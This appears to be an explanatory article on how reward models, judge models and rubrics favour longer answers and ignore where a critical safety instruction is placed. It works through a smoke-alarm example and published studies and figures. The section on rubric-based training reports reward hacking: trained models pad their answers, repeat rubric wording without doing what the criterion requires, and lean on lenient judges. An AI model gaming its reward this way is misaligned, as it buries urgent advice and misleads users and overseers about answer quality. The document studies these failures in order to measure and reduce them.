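Most reward models rest on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If the rewards for two answers to the same prompt are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every reward would not change it.

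Training fits the reward model to the choices people made. For each pair of answers, the model assigns a probability to the one people chose, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. An algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

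The model can use any feature of the text that helps predict the winner, including length, even though length isn't a term in the formula. Suppose longer answers win 60 per cent of comparisons and the model can detect nothing except length. The penalty is lowest if the model always gives the longer answer a 0.6 chance of winning, which means scoring it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. This holds whether people chose those answers for their length or for something that came with it. A real reward model can detect much more than length, but length is easier to detect than sound advice, so the model can end up using length as a proxy for quality.

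### Reply A against reply B

To see how length can outweigh prominence, split the reward into two parts:

reward = *q* + *b* × (number of words / 100)

Here *b* is the reward for each extra 100 words, and *q* covers everything else, including prominence. Suppose reply A gets 0.5 more than reply B for prominence, *b* is 0.2, and the two replies are otherwise equal apart from length. B is about 430 words longer, so it gets 0.86 more for length and leads by 0.36 overall. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.36)), or about 0.59. Without the length term, it would predict that people prefer A with probability 0.62. With the length term, a rival's extra length outweighs A's advantage in prominence once the rival is more than 250 words longer.

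Reply C has B's text with the instruction at the front. With these invented numbers, if C earned the same 0.5 for its placement, it would beat B with probability 0.62 and A with probability 0.70. So a length bias doesn't in itself favour burying the instruction. Whether training leads to B or to C depends on whether the reward model gives any credit for placement.

Training can magnify even a slight preference, such as a probability of 0.59. The algorithm usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength λ, for drifting away from the starting model. In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used λ = 0.04 and also tried 0.12. A reward lead of 0.36 would multiply the odds of writing B rather than A by exp(9), or about 8,000, at the first setting and by about 20 at the second.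 Real training stops well short of this solution but moves in the same direction.

### How much length explained in 2023

Singhal and colleagues measured how far reinforcement learning was just teaching models to write more. They trained versions of Llama-7B, a small language model, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, Stack contains preferences based on votes on technical forum posts, and RLCD contains assistant dialogues with automatically generated preferences. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

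| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
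| Win rate, reward based on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and checked how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT it had hardly risen. Nearly all the increase in reward came from answers moving into longer bands.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length and less for shorter or longer answers. Training on this formula did about as well as training on the learned reward. The win rates come from language models imitating human annotators, and these may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave win rates of only 48 per cent on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than those from length-only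 training. Training for length apparently also changed what the model wrote, perhaps by leading it to describe things more fully.

Reward was strongly linked to length even on WebGPT, where the longer answer was preferred only slightly more than half the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that the models learned little from most pairs. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

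In an older experiment, a small reward model exaggerated a human preference for longer summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people compare each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited summary 88.6 per cent of the time when it was longer and 76.2 per cent when it was shorter. The small reward model preferred it 86.8 and 63.6 per cent of the time, so it nearly matched people on improvements that added text but did much worse on those that removed it. A larger reward model preferred the edited summaries about as often as people did.

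### A reward that levels off

The worked example assumed that every extra 100 words adds the same amount of reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a curve, using a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

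Reply A has 63 words, or about 84 tokens, so on this curve it would already receive most of the reward available for length. If the reward stopped rising at 100 tokens, then under the example's other assumptions B would get only about 0.02 for its length, and A would win with probability 0.62. But the comparisons in this experiment came from fairly short dialogues, and the published curve stops at about 300 tokens, less than half the length of B. The reward from a model trained on longer answers might level off much later.

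The bias was still strong within the range of the data. People had preferred the longer answer in 58 per cent of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on 80.7 per cent of those pairs, but on only 56.9 per cent of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9 per cent and 47.6 per cent, the second being slightly worse than chance.

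### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths questions, which can be answered correctly at short or long length. Each question had an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. They also measured how reward correlated with length on RewardBench 2, a broad set of test prompts and answers.

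| Reward model | Right when the correct answer was concise | Right when it was verbose | Correlation of reward with length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its apparent skill with verbose answers came from their length. All four newer models scored lower when the correct answer was verbose, by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The extra text may also have been poor, because it was written by an 8-billion-parameter model told to make each solution two or three times longer. It is reasonable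 to mark down padding, but a padded correct answer should still rank above a wrong one.

On RewardBench 2, the same four models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because it pools different prompts and some of them need long answers. Training depends more on how the reward varies among answers to one prompt. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday requests and found that the correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The models and prompts were different, but a drop of that size suggests that curation has worked, at least on ordinary requests.

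### Judges and the people they stand in for

When a judge model makes the comparisons, the choice of judge affects how much length counts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers, each containing an original and a longer version meant to add words but no facts. The originals averaged 64 words, almost exactly the length of reply A, and the padded versions averaged 178. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

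| Judge | Simple prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning and rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise answer only with the simple prompt, and its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, it preferred the longer answer. The same two elaborate prompts brought Claude's verdicts closer to human ones on a different benchmark, by 7 and 12 percentage points. A judge that agrees more with people may therefore also share some of their preference for longer answers. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so Soumik scored the judges by actual length.

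*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve judge models. On average, people chose the longer answer in 60.2 per cent of comparisons and the judges in 64.9 per cent. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths were within 25 per cent of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Reply B is more than seven times as long as reply A, so a comparison between them falls well within the range where the judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did.

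### When length carries information

Longer answers may win because they are better. People who compare two answers often want detail, which takes space. Zhao and colleagues concede that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length, and Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content varied together in their pairs. Other researchers have split a judge's preference into a part that depends on how much information an answer carries and a part that doesn't. They concluded that long answers win mainly because they carry more information, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026).

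Soumik's experiment partly supports this. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the complete answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. With the simple prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Three of the judges also favoured padding under that prompt, but Claude and GPT-4o did not, so a judge can reward completeness without rewarding padding.

Extra information can't be justified that way when a short answer is complete. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models on 304 prompts of this kind, such as requests for the capital of Australia or a one-line command, and measured how many characters each reply ran beyond a minimal sufficient answer. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models. Some developers therefore keep it much lower than others, though the measurements don't show that rewards for length caused the excess.

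In the alarm example, B's battery advice is informative, and a rater who is in no danger could prefer B to A for that reason alone. If the 0.86 came entirely from the battery advice and not from length, B would still win with probability 0.59, so a reward model with no length bias can favour B.

Ordinary comparisons can't show which of these explanations is right, because A and B usually differ in both length and content. To separate the effects of the two, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, construct *counterfactual pairs*. Some pairs give roughly the same content at different lengths, and others give different content at about the same length. If a reward model scores the longer version higher in a pair of the first kind, it must be responding to length or wording. Kim and colleagues also use such pairs to train reward models, and report less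 length bias and more concise answers.

Replies A and D are already a pair of the second kind, since both are 400 characters long and only A tells the user to leave. A pair of the first kind would consist of A and a version of A padded to 3,000 characters with no new facts. If a reward model scored the padded version higher, added battery advice could not explain the difference.

### When only the order changes

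Replies B and C fit neither kind of pair. They have the same length, and they also have the same content as Kim and colleagues define it, because that definition allows structure to differ as long as the meaning stays the same. If only content and length mattered, a reward model should give B and C the same score.

A typical reward model has no mechanism that imitates a reader who stops halfway. The models that Fein and colleagues tested process the entire answer and compute the score from their internal state at its last token. They process an instruction even when it comes after 2,100 characters, so a reward model will lower an answer's score for burying an instruction only if the comparisons have trained it to.

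Comparisons like these may give a reward model little reason to connect the position of a sentence with anyone's safety. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* were told to read both answers carefully, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. Someone who reads that thoroughly will find the instruction in both B and C. The annotators also judged which answer was less harmful, and called it a tie in 94.6 per cent of cases. The researchers had picked most of the English prompts to need no special expertise, so few of the judgements can have depended on urgent advice.

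Several studies have tested whether reward models respond to changes in order, though in other settings:

- The reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* were sensitive to shuffled sentences. Shuffling makes a summary harder to follow, so a model could mark it down for incoherence without regard to what comes first.
- Fein and colleagues changed the order of the possible answers listed in the question. For one of the newer models, the accuracy on maths questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. For others the gap was much smaller, and the scored answer itself stayed the same throughout.
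- *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that shuffling the question greatly disturbed the rewards for solutions to reasoning problems, as did cutting out steps of the solution. It did not move a sentence from one part of an answer to another.

Reward models can clearly respond to order, but these results don't show whether they do so for a useful reason. Some research even treats this sensitivity as a fault. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the inputs to reward models in ways that preserved their meaning or their ranking, and found that accuracy sometimes dropped well below chance. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the benchmark uses 28 such changes, one of which converts the text to speech and back. As a remedy, *reWordBench* proposes training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This makes sense for most changes of wording,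 but moving the instruction from the middle of B to the front also preserves the meaning, so a model trained too broadly to ignore such changes could learn to ignore placement.

Researchers have deliberately built rewards that depend on order. *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (2018) trained models on the order of sentences in recipes, then used those models to reward generated recipes whose steps came in a similar order. A reward like that could learn that rinsing off the limescale remover comes before applying the bleach. It would be less useful for the alarm, because ordinary instructions for changing a battery don't begin by telling the reader to go outside.

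*CRoS* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It shuffles the steps of a model's reasoning without rewording them, then compares how likely the final answer is after each order. The method keeps only reorderings that differ enough from the original, as measured by a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (reversed). If B has about 30 sentences, moving two of them to the front leaves that correlation at about 0.8. Because the method is designed to disrupt an argument, it could well discard this reordering as too small, even though it makes a large difference to the reader.

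Judge models respond to formatting, but the formatting they prefer may not help the reader find the instruction. Soumik also gave judges pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the scale used for length. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the markdown only 57 per cent of the time. Such a judge might well prefer the version of B with nine bold phrases to the plain one, even though "Go outside now" is easy to miss in the bold version.

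The missing experiment is simple to run. Researchers would score B and C with the same reward model and compare the scores. They would also need a control, because moving any two sentences to the front might make a reply read oddly. For the control, they could take two sentences about servicing the furnace from the same place in B and move those to the front instead. If moving the instruction raised the score more than moving the furnace advice did, and the pattern held over many dangerous situations, the reward model would be rewarding prominence. If neither move changed the score, training on that reward would not favor C over B, even after developers had removed all length bias.

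## How rubrics pay for content being present

It is hard to tell from the outside why a reward model scores one reply higher than another. But a rubric lists what earns points, so anyone can score replies A to D by hand.

One of the rewards that Gunjal and colleagues tested was the weighted share of criteria met. Written out, it is:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

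Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and *c*₁ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that misses an essential criterion can therefore make up the whole loss by meeting one important and one optional criterion. The score does not depend on where in the answer the judge found the relevant content.

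### The four replies under a simple rubric

Suppose the rubric for the alarm question has one criterion worth 10 points for the critical instruction and five others worth 5 points each.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to go outside at once and call the emergency services | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells the user to take everyone in the home with them | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
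| Names the types of battery the alarm may use | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to open the case | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to tell a low battery from a unit at the end of its life | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains where to install alarms | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score out of 100** | | **42.9** | **100** | **100** | **42.9** |

A and D both earn 15 of the 35 points, although following A gets the user out of the house and following D keeps them inside using a screwdriver. B and C get full marks, so the rubric scores a buried instruction the same as one at the top. If training compared these four replies as a group, it would reinforce B and C equally and discourage A and D equally.

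Giving the critical instruction more weight lowers the scores of answers that omit it, but not of answers that include it where readers may overlook it. If that criterion is worth *W* points, A scores (*W* + 5) / (*W* + 25) and D scores 15 / (*W* + 25), so A beats D when *W* is more than 10. At 100 points, A scores 84% and D scores 12%. B and C score 100% at any weight.

The scores also depend on which criteria the rubric writer chooses. Four criteria on alarms and batteries are defensible, since the user asked about the battery. But a writer who had thought harder about the danger might have asked for the reason to leave and a warning not to go back in. Answer A contains both and B contains neither, so A could score higher. B and C would still tie, because they contain the same sentences.

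### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on scores like these. *Reward hacking* means raising the score while moving away from what it was supposed to measure. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection.

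In each training run, either a weak judge model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) graded the answers. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers only for the evaluation. The strong training judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on about 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak one agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

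This set-up separates two reasons a rising score can be misleading. The training judge may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the judges may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out things that make an answer good.

To measure the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria it had newly marked as met. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed much the same rise. A better judge therefore prevented most of these errors.

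To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the *base model*, the same model before this training. The three models used as reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without a rubric. The judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

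| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Part of this disagreement comes from the instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric included a question about padding and an instruction to count false claims, which drew the judges' attention to faults that the rubrics mostly left out. The judges still decided how much those faults mattered overall, and the verdicts of each of the three judge models, counted separately, favored the base model.

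The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. In reply B, the critical instruction comes 70 per cent of the way through. If an instruction kept that relative position while the answer grew this much, the text before it would increase from about 1,500 characters to about 4,000. The safety rating would hardly change, because it covers dangerous advice and missing warnings, and a warning that comes after 4,000 characters is still present.

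### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the answers got worse because of what the rubrics reward. An answer meets a *presence-based criterion* by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and an *absence-based criterion* by avoiding something, such as a false statement. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts, and found that presence-based criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6 per cent. The remaining 1.1 per cent fitted neither group.

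| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
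| Something the answer must not do | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might become bloated, misleading or irrelevant. So a model trained on such a rubric gains by adding material and loses little if some of it is wrong or useless. Shan and Shao describe two habits that can result. The model may write long answers that look complete but have little substance, or it may repeat words from the rubric, for example by stating that it has ensured safety, without doing what the criterion requires.

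The trained model improved most on safety disclaimers, by almost 35 percentage points. For example, an answer meets one disclaimer criterion if it "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A model can meet this criterion by ending every medical answer with the same standard sentence. A rubric could list that sentence under safety and give it the same weight as the instruction to leave.

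Presence-based criteria are still necessary. Without the 10-point criterion in the alarm rubric, for example, D would lose no points for leaving out the critical instruction. But once the instruction is somewhere in the reply, the assistant can't earn any more points from that criterion, and the remaining points are all for adding other things.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. When they followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer (*r* = 0.53), while meeting absence-based criteria had no relation to length. But training changed many other things about the answers at the same time, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, where presence-based criteria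 have 76.1 per cent of the weight and conciseness fell by 1.38 points instead of 2.91. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts and rubrics also differ in other ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary an instruction's position within an answer or measure its position before and after training. Their results show that rubric training can surround a critical instruction with more text, but not that it pushes the instruction further down.

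### Is the mix of criteria to blame?

If the only problem were a shortage of absence-based criteria, giving them more weight should help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision* with the same small model and the same collection of medical rubrics, and compared each trained model with the base model.

| Reward used in training | Preferred to the base model | Average length in characters |
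|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Their own reward | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Neither of the simple changes helped much. The reward that worked is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of criteria the answer meets and the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. An answer therefore scores high only if both shares are high.

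This would probably not help reply A against B. Ryu and colleagues count a sentence as necessary if it helps to meet a criterion, and under the alarm rubric, most of B's battery advice does. Suppose every sentence in A counts as necessary and correct, but only two-thirds of the sentences in B do. A would score 60 (the harmonic mean of 42.9 and 100), and B would score 80. C would also score 80, because the share of useful sentences doesn't depend on their order.

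*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up points instead. Before any training, its researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in rubric reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than rewording an answer without altering its meaning changed it. In the alarm rubric, deleting the instruction lowers the score by at least 28.6 points. But the medical rubrics had around 30 criteria, so one criterion of average weight would be worth only about three points.

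The researchers then trained a model on these rewards. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the decision right for the particular user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one of the trained model's replies, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, almost exactly as far down as reply B's instruction to leave. Another user wrote only that their baby had a fever and got 10,890 characters back. That reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

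Changing how the points were combined helped more than shortening the answers. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9 when the reward counted a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, with their wording unchanged. It reached 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall rating, a method that also produced the best results for Gunjal and colleagues. Lowering the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. All three scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model assigned the scores, though it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other.

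One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to testing placement. The researchers added relevant but unrequested material to answers, either at the end or worked into the text. In 35 medical cases where the two versions had similar lengths, the reward rose by 41.4 points when the material was at the end and 40.3 when it was worked in. The formula predicts similar gains because it has no term for position. However, the researchers moved the extra material, not the key advice, so the experiment doesn't compare B with C directly.

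### "Says it in the first sentence"

A rubric writer who wanted to separate B from C could change the 10-point criterion to "tells the user in the first sentence to go outside". This is a *compound criterion* because the reply has to meet two requirements. C meets both and keeps its score of 100. B gives the instruction later, so a judge who applies the criterion correctly would lower its score to 71.4. A judge who accepts the instruction anywhere in the reply would leave B at 100.

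Judges often make this kind of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected, and had language models describe and sort the reasons. In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, usually one of two joint requirements. In another 34.6 per cent, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. The remaining 29.4 per cent were loose matches, in which the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim.

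The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both made these errors even though every judge was instructed to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied all of its parts.

A judge could wrongly pass a reply on a criterion that requires the first sentence to tell the user to go outside. The judge might find "go outside now" after 2,100 characters and overlook its position. If the reply opened with "a beeping alarm can be serious", the judge might decide that this implies leaving, or accept it because it concerns the same danger. During training, the assistant would earn points for the replies the judge accepted and would learn to write more like them.

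Judges also make mistakes of this kind in other settings. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that passed a research report with some required fields missing from a table, because the row contained the market, the study period and the main conclusion. Judges can also be too strict. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the right filter for matches with public code, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter necessary.

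Splitting a compound criterion is a common remedy, but it doesn't work well here. If the two criteria were "tells the user to go outside" and "opens with an instruction", a version of B that began with "Open the battery case" would meet both. *Rubricon* (2026) advises rubric writers to put one statement in each criterion, so that a partly correct answer can earn partial credit, but it allows an exception when two things are useful only together, such as a place's longitude and latitude. An urgent instruction and its position at the top are a similar pair, since the position has no value without the instruction.

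None of these studies tested a criterion about position. Seeing which sentence comes first might be easier for a judge than deciding whether a vague remark amounts to a medical claim. But the judge in Mahmoud's experiment graded every criterion for an answer in a single pass, and an assistant under training can produce thousands of answers, some of which may exploit a weakness in the judge's grading. A developer would have to measure the judge's error rate on replies like B and C before relying on such a criterion.

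### Safety weights and short expert answers

Some rubrics put much more weight on safety. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, such as what to do about a fever after an egg retrieval. Clinicians wrote four to six reference answers to each question, and a judge model graded the models' answers against 23 criteria. An answer gains 6 points if it contains no unsafe advice and loses 5 if it contains any. It gains 5 points for including everything essential to safety and another 5 for recognising urgency, and loses 4 for each of these it fails to do. Meeting a formatting criterion gains only 2 points, and failing it loses 1. The five safety criteria account for 42 of the 150 points between the worst and best possible scores.

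Maurya and colleagues intended these weights to stop a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well. The formatting criterion can't outweigh a safety failure, but the other criteria together can. An answer that gave unsafe advice, left out something essential and missed the urgency would lose 29 points. If it met every other criterion, it would still score 80.7 per cent, just above the 80 per cent that the benchmark counts as correct. This case is artificial, because such an answer would probably also fail on its main clinical conclusion.

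The published results show a milder version of the same problem. In tests from March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal total scores, 67.1 and 66.8 per cent. But 27.0 per cent of Claude's answers contained unsafe advice or an unsafe omission, compared with 47.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Maurya and colleagues report this harm rate separately, so readers can see the difference. A model trained on the total score alone would get almost the same reward at either harm rate.

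The clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while Maurya and colleagues put typical model answers at 200 to 500. Reply A has 63 words and reply B has about 500. The clinicians were writing reference answers, not advising someone in danger, so 94 words isn't a target for an assistant, but it suggests that people with long clinical experience leave out much of what models include. No WHBench criterion rewards brevity, and few 94-word answers could cover everything on its list, which includes alternative diagnoses, follow-up, social circumstances and references to guidelines. One response is to correct scores for length, as some health benchmarks now do.

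WHBench has no criterion for placement either. An answer that mentions the urgency in its last paragraph can earn the same 5 points for recognising it as an answer that opens with it. Depending on the model, between 88.7 and 100 per cent of answers passed this criterion, so models that nearly always mention the urgency can gain little more from it.

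## What length penalties correct and what they miss

OpenAI adjusts its models' health scores for length in its recent *system cards*, its published reports on testing each new model. The rule is simple enough to apply to replies A to D by hand. Researchers have also tried to remove length bias from reward models. Correcting a reward model has more influence on what an assistant learns to write than adjusting a test score does, but it can have side effects.

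### OpenAI's adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the rule for HealthBench and three related benchmarks, all scored from 0 to 100. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. A longer answer loses points in proportion to the excess, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate:

adjusted score = score − *k* × (length − 2,000) / 500

The rate *k* is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (which covers questions from clinicians), 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus.

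OpenAI notes that a longer answer may be better if it adds valuable information, but that length alone can also raise a score without making the answer safer or more usable.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card on the versions released in ChatGPT in August, explains where the rates come from. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and computed an adjustment that is linear in length. The HealthBench rate therefore seems to be roughly what a model gained, on average, by writing 500 more characters. If so, the rule cancels the usual benefit of writing more but doesn't reward brevity beyond that. The low rate for HealthBench Consensus fits this reading, because models already score about 95 there and can gain little by writing more.

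OpenAI presents the adjustment as a way of reporting results and has not disclosed using it as a reward in training. The prompts contained no details of the penalty, so the models couldn't shorten their answers in response to it during the test.

### What the adjustment does to the health scores

The table gives average answer lengths in characters, with scores before and after the adjustment.

| Model | HealthBench length | Before | After | Professional length | Before | After |
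|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

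The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the same rates. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September because the original tests were misconfigured. Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have HealthBench sections.

On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest score in the table before OpenAI's length adjustment and the lowest after it. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by 13.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged only 1,764 characters, so its score rose by 1.4 points. Sol's answers were 549 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's and scored 2.8 points lower before the adjustment. At OpenAI's rate, answers that much shorter would be expected to score 3.3 points lower, so length can account for the whole drop. OpenAI describes the two models'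 HealthBench results as flat.

The adjustment matters less for the recent gains on HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 before any adjustment, and its answers were about 600 characters shorter, so extra length can't explain the improvement.

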